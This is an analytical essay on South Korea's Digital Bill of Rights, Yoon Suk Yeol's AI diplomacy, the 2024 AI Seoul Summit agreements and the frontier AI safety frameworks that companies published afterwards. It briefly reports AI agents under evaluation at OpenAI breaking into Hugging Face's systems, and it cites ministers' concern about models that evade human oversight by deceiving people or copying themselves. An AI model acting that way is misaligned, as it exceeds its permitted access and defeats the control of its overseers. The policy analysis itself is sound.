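# Yoon Suk Yeol's AI Diplomacy and the 2024 AI Seoul Summit

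## Yoon's call for a new digital order and Korea's Digital Bill of Rights

Yoon Suk Yeol was president of South Korea from May 2022 until the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. In speeches abroad in 2022 and 2023, he called for a "new digital order", meaning shared international norms for developing and using digital technology, including AI. His government published a charter on the subject, the Digital Bill of Rights, in September 2023. In May 2024 he co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

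A norm is a shared expectation about how states, companies or people ought to behave. Governments can write norms into law or leave them non-binding, with no legal penalty for breaking them. The Seoul summit mainly concerned frontier AI, which is highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models. Yoon's earlier speeches covered a much wider range of subjects, from schooling to the ownership of data, and frontier AI was at most a small part of them.

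### The New York speech of 2022

Yoon first called for a new digital order on 21 September 2022 at New York University, during a visit for the UN General Assembly. In his *Keynote Address by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Digital Vision Forum* (2022), he argued that digital change now extended across politics, the economy, society and culture, and that people needed "a new level of digital order" to preserve universal values in those areas. Freedom came first among those values. He warned that if might and self-interest governed digital technology, it would itself become a controlling power. Instead, he proposed a fair framework of "voluntary norms".

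The rest of Yoon's call was a list of aims, and he did not say who would write the norms. He said everyone should have equal access to digital data and use it responsibly. Governments should rethink the use of personal information as public data while still protecting it. No class should monopolise the digital ecosystem, and the digital divide between people with good access to digital technology and those without should not widen. Yoon also wanted support for access at home and abroad and better digital education, and he promised to share Korea's achievements with developing countries.

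The English translation of this speech on the presidential office's website does not contain the phrase "bill of rights" or list five principles, and it mentions AI once, in a remark that humans and AI will live side by side. A wire report of the day, The Korea Times' *Yoon says digital technology should expand freedom*, does not mention a bill of rights either. Later accounts still often treat the speech as a call for a digital bill of rights, and *South Korea*, a commentary by Park, Chae and Mok, three lawyers at the Seoul firm Lee & Ko, traces the charter's five principles back to it. Yoon announced five principles at the same university a year later, which probably explains the confusion.

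The phrase entered government policy within days, when the government published its Korea Digital Strategy. Lim's *Protecting Citizens' Fundamental Rights in the Digital Age* reported that one of the strategy's detailed tasks was to establish a Digital Bill of Rights. At a science ministry meeting on that task, before the charter was drafted, the legal researcher Hong Seon-gi told officials that such a document would not be binding but could guide lawmakers. Yoon himself had adopted the phrase by January 2023, when he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that Korea would write a Digital Bill of Rights and make the enjoyment of digital technology a universal human right.

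### The Paris argument for an international body

Yoon made his fullest case for a new digital order at the Sorbonne on 21 June 2023. In *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Paris Digital Vision Forum* (2023), he compared the digital transformation to the French Revolution, which had given much of the world its legal order. ChatGPT had been released by then, and AI had become central to his argument. He said that nobody had yet defined the rights and duties attached to works people make with AI, and that this confusion carried a serious risk of losing control over processes and results.

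Yoon then reasoned in steps, starting from the claim that digital technology crosses borders and connects people everywhere at once. It does so only as far as states allow. The Washington Times (2023) pointed out that China blocks most large foreign platforms and that Korea itself filters North Korean media and pornographic sites. Park Yun-kyu, the vice minister of science who presented the charter to the press, conceded to the paper that national interests had divided the internet. A weaker version of Yoon's premise still holds, because a government will find it harder to keep out malicious code or a deepfake made abroad than to block a website.

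Yoon concludes that the rules must be shared too. But governments can have a reason to coordinate on a problem that crosses borders and still disagree about the right rule. *The New Social Contract and the Digital Bill of Rights* (Jo, 2024) describes Europe and China as stressing the protection of personal information and national control over data, while the United States and Canada have backed its free movement across borders. Jo, a political researcher at Korea University, counts global cooperation among the things a digital society needs. But the split is over interests and values, and an appeal to universal values will not close it. Park Yun-kyu said that Korea would cooperate with nations "that share our universal values", which sounds more like a group of like-minded countries than a universal order.

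Yoon then argued that shared rules need an institution and proposed a new international organisation to set rules on digital ethics. He wanted information about risks to be shared promptly, regulatory systems to act on it, and strict sanctions for violations. Nine months earlier in New York, the norms had been voluntary. He did not explain the change or say who would impose the sanctions, and I doubt many governments would have given a new body that power.

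Duplication was also an issue. A month before the Paris speech, Yoon's science ministry had taken a plan to the cabinet that relied on existing forums. According to Asia Economy's *Will AI Copyright Be Recognized... Government to Establish Digital Bill of Rights*, the ministry planned to press Korea's position at the G20, the UN and the OECD, and to start a new digital forum under the OECD.

Finally, Yoon argued that the UN should preferably lead. Nearly every state belongs to it, and a body meant to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries should include the poor ones. But politics makes UN leadership difficult. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want scientific advice that fits political realities, that scientists need freedom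 from political influence, and that an institution that fails to balance the two loses its authority. Oweke was writing about a panel that only gives advice, and a UN body that had to enforce rules would presumably have a harder time.

The UN has since taken a more modest approach. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts from all regions, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. The panel first met in March 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) recorded that the panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first dialogue was due to open in Geneva. In September the panel issued its first brief on a single subject, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that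 hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief.

The two bodies provide evidence and a place for discussion, but they make no binding rules and impose no penalties. They therefore match Yoon's request for shared information about risks, but not his request for an organisation to set rules. It is hard to tell how far Korea influenced them, because it was one of many contributors to the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement they grew out of. Korea had planned to present its charter at a forum on the compact in Seoul in October 2023.

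Yoon returned to New York in September 2023. His General Assembly speech on the 20th was chiefly about arms dealings between North Korea and Russia and Busan's bid for the 2030 World Expo, but Asia Economy's *Yoon Shouted 'Digital' 15 Times... A Bolder Second UN Speech* counted the word "digital" 15 times in 15 minutes. Yoon called the digital divide an economic divide, warned of fake news spread through the misuse of AI, and said that Korea would soon propose its charter. The next day, in *Keynote address by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the New York Digital Vision Forum* (2023), he told his audience that meeting them was more meaningful than his UN speech. He also announced the five principles and repeated his call for an international organisation.

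### What the charter contains

The Ministry of Science and ICT published the charter on 25 September 2023, after reporting it to the cabinet. Its formal title calls it a charter of values and principles for a "digital shared prosperity society", but it is better known by its subtitle, the Digital Bill of Rights. It has a preamble and 28 short articles in six chapters. The first chapter states five principles, and each of the other five develops one of them. The full text is in the ministry's *디지털 권리장전 해설서* (2024), a handbook that explains the charter article by article.

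| Chapter | Articles | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fundamental principles | 1–5 | Freedom and rights; fair access and equal opportunity; safety and trust; innovation; human well-being |
| 2. Freedom and rights | 6–11 | Access, expression, diversity, personal information, non-digital alternatives, work and rest |
| 3. Fair access and equal opportunity | 12–16 | Competition, digital assets, digital literacy, open data, social safety nets |
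| 4. Safety and trust | 17–21 | Ethical development, digital risks, privacy, false and harmful content, children |
| 5. Innovation | 22–25 | Freedom to innovate, regulatory reform, state support, conflicts over new services |
| 6. Human well-being | 26–28 | Environment, the divide between countries, international norms |

Article 10, a single sentence, says everyone may demand a non-digital alternative "in the public domain". The ministry has in mind a telephone line or a staffed counter, both for government offices and for essential services, such as energy, transport and water, that public institutions provide. Surveys that the ministry cites show the need for such alternatives, with 64.2% of older people having struggled with self-service kiosks and 85% of kiosks unusable from a wheelchair. But many of those kiosks are in shops and restaurants, where Article 10 does not apply and customers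 have only the general promise of equal access in Article 6. Park, Chae and Mok suggest a broad reading of Article 10 under which citizens could also insist that public bodies decide their cases without AI. That would make it one of the more consequential provisions in the charter, but the ministry does not go that far in its handbook.

Article 11 covers safe work in the new kinds of jobs that digital technology creates, and rest away from digital connection, which the ministry calls a right not to be connected. Its main example of the safety problem is delivery riders who hurry and have accidents because an algorithm gives fewer jobs to riders with poor ratings. The handbook is vague about what employers must do. Firms should "make efforts" not to lengthen the working day unfairly, and the government action on record is an expert group discussing the rights of such workers.

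Article 18, the main provision on danger, requires means and procedures for preventing and managing digital risks, and open, intelligible information about them. The ministry takes digital risks to mean fires and other disasters at data centres, hacking, and the safety of self-driving cars and robots, and does not list frontier AI. Its comments on the article allow for legal duties on whoever creates or manages a risk, and for penalties. Amended laws had already extended disaster-management duties to seven online service companies, including Naver, and eight data-centre operators. The charter's preamble and 28 articles never mention AI by name, although the ministry and outside lawyers apply many of the articles to it.

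Article 23, the deregulation clause, requires the regulatory framework to respect "private autonomy". It also requires "unreasonable regulations" to be improved in light of the pace of technological change, the maturity of the industry and what society will accept. Yoon had been blunter in New York, where he said that ineffective rules that stifle innovation "must be actively removed". The ministry is more careful, writing that reform can mean tightening a rule when a new technology brings new dangers.

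Two of Yoon's Paris themes are weaker or absent in the Digital Bill of Rights. Article 28 commits states to cooperate on universal digital norms and their enforcement, but it does not mention a new organisation. The bill also omits the unsettled ownership of works made with AI, which was one of Yoon's main reasons for wanting a new order. When reporters asked about ownership at the launch, Park Yun-kyu called it a separate issue that the culture ministry was reviewing, according to Asia Economy's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'*.

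### Articles that pull against each other

Suppose a regulator requires a long safety trial before a company may put self-driving cars on the road. A supporter of the trial can cite Article 18, since the ministry names such cars among the risks. The company can cite Article 23 and argue that the trial is an unreasonable rule for a young industry. The charter does not rank one article above the other. The handbook suggests that companies put the public interest first and write their own rules to limit risks, but this assumes that the company and the regulator already agree.

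Other articles have the same problem. Article 7 allows people to speak freely online, while Article 20 calls for an environment that prevents the creation and spread of false information, but neither specifies who decides what is false. Article 9 gives people control over their personal information, while Article 15 promotes the opening of data. This second pair is less of a problem because Article 15 guarantees access mainly to public data.

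The drafters knew about the conflict between safety and innovation. The charter's ideal of a "digital shared prosperity society" comes from a research programme, begun in 2021, that sorted possible futures by whether society pursues innovation or puts safety first, and by whether many people or only a few benefit. Shared prosperity is the future with innovation and wide benefits. In a public survey, 62.3% of respondents preferred it, and 27.4% chose the safety-first society with wide benefits. The research treated safety and innovation as competing priorities, but the charter promised both. Park, Chae and Mok thought the government favoured innovation in practice. They wrote that it believed promoting a strong AI industry through self-regulation mattered more than strong state control.

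### Is it a bill of rights?

The Korean charter sets out some entitlements, as an ordinary bill of rights does, but it provides no complaints body or remedy for people who are refused them. Seven of its 28 articles open with "Every individual" and state a freedom or an entitlement. Most of the others direct policy, often without naming who should act ("appropriate measures shall be taken"). The charter is not legally binding, and the National Assembly never passed it. "It is not a law by itself," Park Yun-kyu told The Washington Times, adding that a society also needs ethics and other norms. The New York Sun's *'Digital Bill of Rights' Eyed by South Korea* described the language as too high-flown to serve as a standard that countries and companies would agree on.

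Korea's Digital Bill of Rights has no legal force, so nobody can invoke it in court. The same is true of most of the internet and digital bills of rights that civic groups, companies and governments have issued since the 1990s. Portugal is an exception. It passed its digital rights charter as a statute in 2021, then had to amend the article on disinformation a year later after critics complained that there had been too little debate. Korea avoided that kind of dispute by keeping its charter non-binding.

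Jo's 2024 paper is the most careful criticism of the charter. It began as a chapter in a report for the Korea Information Society Development Institute, one of the state institutes that had helped prepare the charter. Jo first objects to the charter's content, arguing that the government never explained why existing human rights law fails in the digital world or how the charter would fill the gap. Jo adds that the main rights, from access and expression to control of personal data, were already part of Korean constitutional and statutory law, so restating them did little beyond making the government's policy aims clear.

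The ministry's own commentary largely supports Jo here. It ties Articles 7, 8, 9, 19 and 22 to rights the constitution already protects: free expression, non-discrimination, control over personal information, privacy and the freedom to choose an occupation. It gives no constitutional basis for Articles 10 and 11. If the charter adds anything for the individual, it is probably the non-digital alternative and the right to disconnect in those two articles.

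Jo's second complaint is that the drafting was top-down and rushed, planned and finished within a year. The government can answer that it held 14 consultation meetings, with young people, businesses, university presidents and others, and that groups for older people, disabled people and consumers sat on its advisory council. Jo prefers the approach of Canada, which held 30 discussions across the country before issuing its Digital Charter in 2019. But Canada only began those discussions in June 2018, so it also took about a year, and the complaint about speed seems to me the weakest part of the case. The order of events is a stronger objection. The cabinet set the September deadline in May and planned to open the online forum for ordinary citizens only in August. The ministry's survey of specific digital problems and public opinion on them came out in January 2024, four months after the charter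 it might have informed.

Jo's third complaint is that the charter came without a plan for carrying it out, whereas comparable national charters abroad generally had one. At the launch, the ministry promised an AI act (the later AI Basic Act) and a digital inclusion act, and said it would help other ministries revise their policies. But Park Yun-kyu admitted that there had been no concrete discussion of which body would coordinate the work. A government-wide plan came later, which partly answers the complaint. A lecture by Jong-sung Hwang on Korean digital policy lists 20 policy actions under the plan, including the right to disconnect and alternatives to digital services.

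The ministry's broader defence was that critics were wrong to expect legal force from the charter. In October 2023, Lee reported in *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard* that Park Yun-kyu hoped lawmakers and companies would follow the charter much as courts follow the constitution. Declarations do sometimes shape later laws, but the charter differs from a constitution in the most important respect, which is that no court enforces it or settles conflicts between its articles. Korea's Constitutional Court can strike down a statute that violates the constitution, and it must decide between constitutional rights when they collide. Under the charter, a legislator who dislikes Article 18 can quote Article 23 instead. When the ministry asked the public what was needed to put the charter into practice, the most common answer, from 53.5% of respondents, was reform of laws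 and institutions.

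## What governments agreed at the AI Seoul Summit

Until 2024, Yoon had set out his new digital order only in speeches and in a charter for Korea alone. The AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 was his chance to reach an agreement with other governments. They agreed to three non-binding texts, whose most specific passages concern the severe risks of frontier AI, a subject Yoon had seldom raised.

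### How Korea became co-host

Britain hosted the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They promised to work on identifying shared AI safety risks, but Nam (2024) noted in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* that they did not define those risks in detail.

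In her opening remarks at Bletchley, Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, announced that Korea and France would host the next two summits, in six months and a year respectively, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023). Yoon joined the leaders by video the next day and warned that disinformation could undermine freedom and democracy, as Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* (2023).

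Yoon's state visit to Britain later that month confirmed the existing plan. In the UK Government's *The Downing Street Accord* (2023), he and Sunak promised to co-host "a mini, virtual Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit". The promise takes up one clause of a long agreement that also covers sanctions patrols and offshore wind. They also recognised a need for global norms that promote innovation in digital technology while minimising risks, and listed AI safety and the digital divide among their common interests. The accord thus covered safety, innovation and inclusivity, which became the summit's three themes six months later.

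Korea wanted international standing in AI, and its science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said after the Bletchley summit that it would do its utmost to become the centre of international discussion on AI norms, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*. At Bletchley he had also promoted low-power AI chips as an answer to AI's electricity use, which suited Korea's large chip industry. By May 2024 the ambition had grown. Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week* reported that Yoon's science secretary, Park Sang-ook, hoped the Seoul summit would help Korea become one of the world's top three AI nations.

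Britain mainly wanted to continue the work begun at Bletchley and have AI companies report on the safety promises they had made there. In the UK Government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, the British minister, Donelan, talked about keeping AI safety on the international agenda, while her Korean counterpart, Lee, hoped for cooperation on "not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion". Britain had little reason to object to these additions because Sunak's government had chosen not to regulate the development of frontier AI by law.

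### The case Yoon and Sunak made

On 20 May, the day before the summit, Yoon and Sunak published a joint article headlined "Only global AI standards can stop a race to the bottom" in Korea's JoongAng Ilbo and Britain's i newspaper. In such a race, each company or country cuts back on safety for fear that a less careful rival will get ahead.

The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit* summarised the two leaders' three principles: innovation, safety and inclusivity. To promote innovation, they wanted governments to invest in computing infrastructure and research and avoid regulating startups too heavily. On safety, they said governments had agreed at Bletchley to assess the risks of AI, and it was now the companies' turn to do more. On inclusivity, they said everyone should benefit from AI, and their two countries would look for partners to apply it to problems such as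 poverty and climate change.

Yoon and Sunak proposed to ask companies "to do more to show how they assess and respond to risk", which is a weak remedy for the problem they described. If competition pushes developers to cut corners, a company that keeps to a voluntary standard can fall behind one that ignores it, which is a reason to want rules that bind everybody. This openness could help a little, since a developer that can see its rivals testing their models has less reason to skip its own tests, but it would not stop a company willing to look bad. The advice on startups is also awkward, because a startup can build frontier AI. Mistral, a French company about a year old, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the voluntary company promises announced at the summit.

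Yoon put safety first when he opened the leaders' session. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) presented the meeting as the next step after his New York and Paris speeches and the Digital Bill of Rights, and repeated his case for global norms. He said that innovation required "free and open research and development", and that the benefits should reach people regardless of where they lived or what they earned. He said Korea would pursue safety, innovation and inclusion "in a harmonious manner" and open its own AI safety institute.

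Yoon named two dangers, the digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes. He did not mention weapons or AI that escapes human control, which his science minister's meeting would take up the next day. He also left out the new international organisation he had proposed in Paris and New York. Instead he spoke of bringing together existing efforts, such as the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI and the G7's Hiroshima Process, which had produced guidelines for developers. *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Ramage, 2024) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further at the same session, calling for "universal guardrails" and supporting the creation of a UN office for AI.

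### Who attended

Yoon and Sunak chaired the leaders' session online on 21 May. The other participants were the remaining G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, the European Union and international organisations including the UN and the OECD, along with eleven companies and other private bodies. On 22 May, Lee and Donelan chaired a larger meeting of ministers in person in Seoul. Korea's foreign ministry held a conference, the AI Global Forum, at the same site that day, and many of the same people attended.

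The organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as they had at Bletchley. Chinese officials, academics and companies came to Seoul and took part in the safety discussions, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China did not join the ministers' text, but Zhipu, a Chinese company, signed the company promises.

Expectations for the summit were low. A Reuters analysis from late April, published by Daily Sabah as *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024), found that several invitees planned not to attend. The Canadian and Dutch governments said they would not attend, yet both countries signed texts at the summit. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters it would be hard to get beyond the broad agreement reached at Bletchley.

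### The three texts

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints all three.

| Text | Who agreed it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | General aims for AI governance |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May | The same leaders, as an annex to the declaration | Cooperation between governments on the science of AI safety |
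| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative | Severe risks of frontier AI, plus measures on innovation and inclusivity |

In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and said international discussions of AI governance should cover all three. They supported creating AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test AI models and research their risks. They also asked for "interoperability between AI governance frameworks", meaning that countries would keep different rules but try to make them work together. A company could then, for example, use much the same risk assessment in several places. This falls well short of the common rules Yoon had asked for in Paris, but it let the European Union, which was adopting a binding AI law, agree on a text with governments that had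 no such law.

The Seoul Statement of Intent is narrower and more practical. Two institutes that test the same model with different questions, or score its answers differently, can reach different conclusions about whether it is dangerous. The leaders therefore wanted their institutes' methods to be compatible. The possible steps they listed were sharing information about models, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly creating tests and data. The language is cautious ("these steps may include", "where appropriate"). The British government announced the news under the headline *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, though the leaders had agreed to a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Still, the plan did not depend on legal force, because Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore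 already had institutes that could act on that ambition.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement covers danger most fully. In it, ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself without permission. Bennett's doubt proved partly wrong here, because ministers from 27 countries had now described specific model behaviours that governments should look for.

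Ministers then said they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the level of risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They aimed to develop proposals for consideration before the French summit. A usable threshold for biological weapons would have to specify what counts as meaningful help, how much training the recipient has, and which test measures that help, but the ministers left these questions for later.

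They also left out what a government should do once a model crosses a threshold. Donelan said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe". A shared government threshold would thus have worked as a common warning level, with each country free to decide its response.

The rest of the ministers' text covers access to computing and other AI resources for small firms and researchers, AI in public services, digital education and help for developing countries. The ministers also encourage low-power AI chips, which Lee had promoted since Bletchley.

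### Did the wider agenda dilute safety?

Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser to Yoon, defended the three goals on grounds of balance, telling reporters that Bletchley had focused on safety and that Seoul would also discuss AI's "positive aspects and how AI can contribute to humanity". Critics argued that the summits mattered because they were about safety, and that governments already had plenty of places to discuss everything else about AI. In *The AI Seoul Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson saw "some merit" in this criticism but still counted the planned network of institutes as a substantive result.

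The texts agreed in Seoul only partly support the critics. The Statement of Intent is entirely about safety. The Ministerial Statement has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity, and its main new task with a target date is the work on severe-risk thresholds. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Ima Bello, who represented the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, praised the summits as the only international forum where AI safety dominated the agenda. If the wider programme took anything away from safety in Seoul, it was more likely time and attention than space in the agreed texts.

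Another argument for a wide agenda is that it keeps more states involved. A government with no frontier AI company has little reason to attend a meeting about testing frontier AI, but more reason to attend if the meeting also covers education and development. But participation did not grow in Seoul, where 27 countries agreed to the Ministerial Statement, compared with 28 for the Bletchley Declaration. Mexico and New Zealand were new, while Brazil, China and Ireland were missing. Brazil's absence may have been unrelated to the agenda, since its government had mentioned a clash with a G20 event it was hosting that week.

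Inclusivity also had little effect on who made the decisions. All ten countries at the leaders' session were rich, and developing countries such as Kenya, India and Indonesia joined only at the ministers' stage. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that trade unions and civil society were poorly represented, as they had been at Bletchley. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data thought the main gain from Seoul was that the discussion had expanded to include more known harms, whereas Bletchley had focused on speculative ones.

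A more basic weakness of both the declaration and Korea's Digital Bill of Rights is that neither states which goal should take priority when goals conflict. Safety and innovation often support each other, because people avoid products they distrust. The declaration calls them inter-related, but that does not help a government decide whether to delay a model that could aid both drug researchers and weapon makers.

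Other critics objected to relying on voluntary promises at all. Geoffrey Cain, a writer on Chinese surveillance, told The Washington Times (2024) that company pledges would not solve a problem as large as the struggle between democracies and authoritarian states over AI. Davies compared AI with medicines, where governments gave regulators the power to keep a product off the market and detailed standards developed from there. Without that power, Davies argued, companies "have all the leverage, because they can simply decide to walk away."

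Davies is right about leverage, but the argument applies better to national law than to the Seoul texts. A summit held less than seven months after Bletchley was unlikely to produce a treaty, but each government could still have given its own regulators the powers Davies wanted. A fairer test of the Seoul texts is whether governments did what they said they would by the dates they chose.

### What governments did next

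The governments built the network of institutes. It met in San Francisco in November 2024, as Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, had announced during the Seoul summit. American, British and Singaporean testers ran a first joint exercise on one of Meta's Llama models. In 2025 members tested AI agents together, looking at fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

Governments dropped the word "safety" from these names in 2025. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February and put more weight on crime and national security. In June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose brief stressed voluntary standards and American competitiveness. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Right after Seoul, Bello had called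 for a coordinator as the next step. The technical cooperation has so far continued under the new names.

Ministers in Seoul welcomed an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and resolved to support later ones. Bengio's group published the full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The reports give governments a shared account of the research but leave them to decide how much risk to accept.

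The Seoul process stalled on setting shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The OECD consulted the public about risk thresholds in 2024, and ministers had wanted proposals ready for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, but governments adopted no shared thresholds there. French officials had already told CSIS that safety would be only one of the summit's five topics. About 60 countries supported a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 concentrated on access to AI and its use in development. The United States and China both supported its closing declaration, which also set no severe-risk thresholds.

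A week after the Seoul summit, Ramage wrote that "a common intergovernmental AI framework may be beginning to take shape". His employer, the Korea Economic Institute of America, is a registered agent of a Korean public body. His hope now looks too optimistic. The later summits give some support to the idea that broad agendas attract more states, but those states agreed to less on safety than 27 countries had in Seoul. Seoul did not necessarily cause this drift away from safety. France and India chose their own priorities, Sunak lost office in July 2024, and a new American administration took over three weeks before the Paris summit. When Hugging Face was broken into in 2026, governments still had no international agreement on how capable of hacking an AI agent must be to count as a severe risk.

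### Korea's other AI meetings of 2024

Korea hosted two more international meetings that year with AI as a main subject. At the third Summit for Democracy, held in Seoul in March, Yoon said that AI and new digital technologies must promote democracy, and he again presented the Digital Bill of Rights. In September, Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a subject that critics thought the May summit had neglected. Sixty-one countries, including the United States and Britain, endorsed its non-binding Blueprint for Action, agreeing that humans remain responsible for the use of military AI and should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it.

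## What AI companies promised in Seoul and what they did

Governments never agreed, in Seoul or afterwards, on how much risk from frontier AI is too much. Companies had promised to decide this for themselves. On the first day of the summit, Britain and Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. Keeping the commitments meant publishing a framework, including in it what the company had promised, and then following it. There is good evidence on whether companies published frameworks, but much less on whether they followed them.

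### The text and the signatories

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight commitments, and the first four set out successive steps for managing a model's risks. A company assesses the risks before releasing the model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and monitors how close the model is to them. It then explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or by protecting its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) from theft. Finally, it decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and "in the extreme" it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

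The other commitments mainly cover accountability and transparency. Companies promised to assign staff and money to this work, report publicly on it, and explain what part outsiders play in it. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but should still share these with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". They agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

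These qualifications let each company decide which risks are intolerable and which mitigations are adequate, so a company could set a threshold so high that it never has to stop. The text limits this freedom a little. Companies should take advice on their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies may change their approach if they tell the public and give their reasons.

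Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, days before the deadline. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Yoshua Bengio called the promises a step forward but said regulation would have to accompany them.

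### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, which means eight of the 20 signatories had not. The number was the same in September 2026, when *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the frameworks. Its list of dates shows how much of this work came after Seoul.

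| First published a framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework found | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

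The three companies at the top of the table would probably have had frameworks without the summit, and Google DeepMind published its first version only four days before it. The summit's influence is clearer in February 2025, when seven companies published frameworks within about two weeks of the deadline. xAI did not replace its draft until August.

The companies that signed the commitments came from more countries than those that published frameworks. None of the three Chinese signatories published one, and neither did Mistral. Some of the eight companies without a framework might answer that they do not build frontier AI, which is all the commitments cover. That would be reasonable from Samsung or IBM, but the companies had promised a framework by a certain date and had not reserved the right to decide later that they did not need one.

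A published framework is also weak evidence of good practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last and gave it a failing grade, but it also gave a failing grade to xAI, which has a framework.

### What the companies put in them

In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. A model at this level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI will deploy it. A higher threshold, "Critical", also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI settled some of the questions that ministers had left open in Seoul, such as how much training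 the recipient has, but it must still judge whether help is "meaningful" and whether safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk.

By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's has none. Amazon's and xAI's have conditions for halting deployment but not development. That omission matters because a company can use a dangerous model internally, or have it stolen, before any release.

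Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every peer would score 51%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

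These scores measure how thorough a company's written framework is, not how careful the company is in practice. The criteria also go beyond the Seoul text, which did not ask for a dedicated risk executive or an internal audit, so a median of 18% does not mean that the typical company kept about a fifth of its promise. Stelling and her co-authors say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

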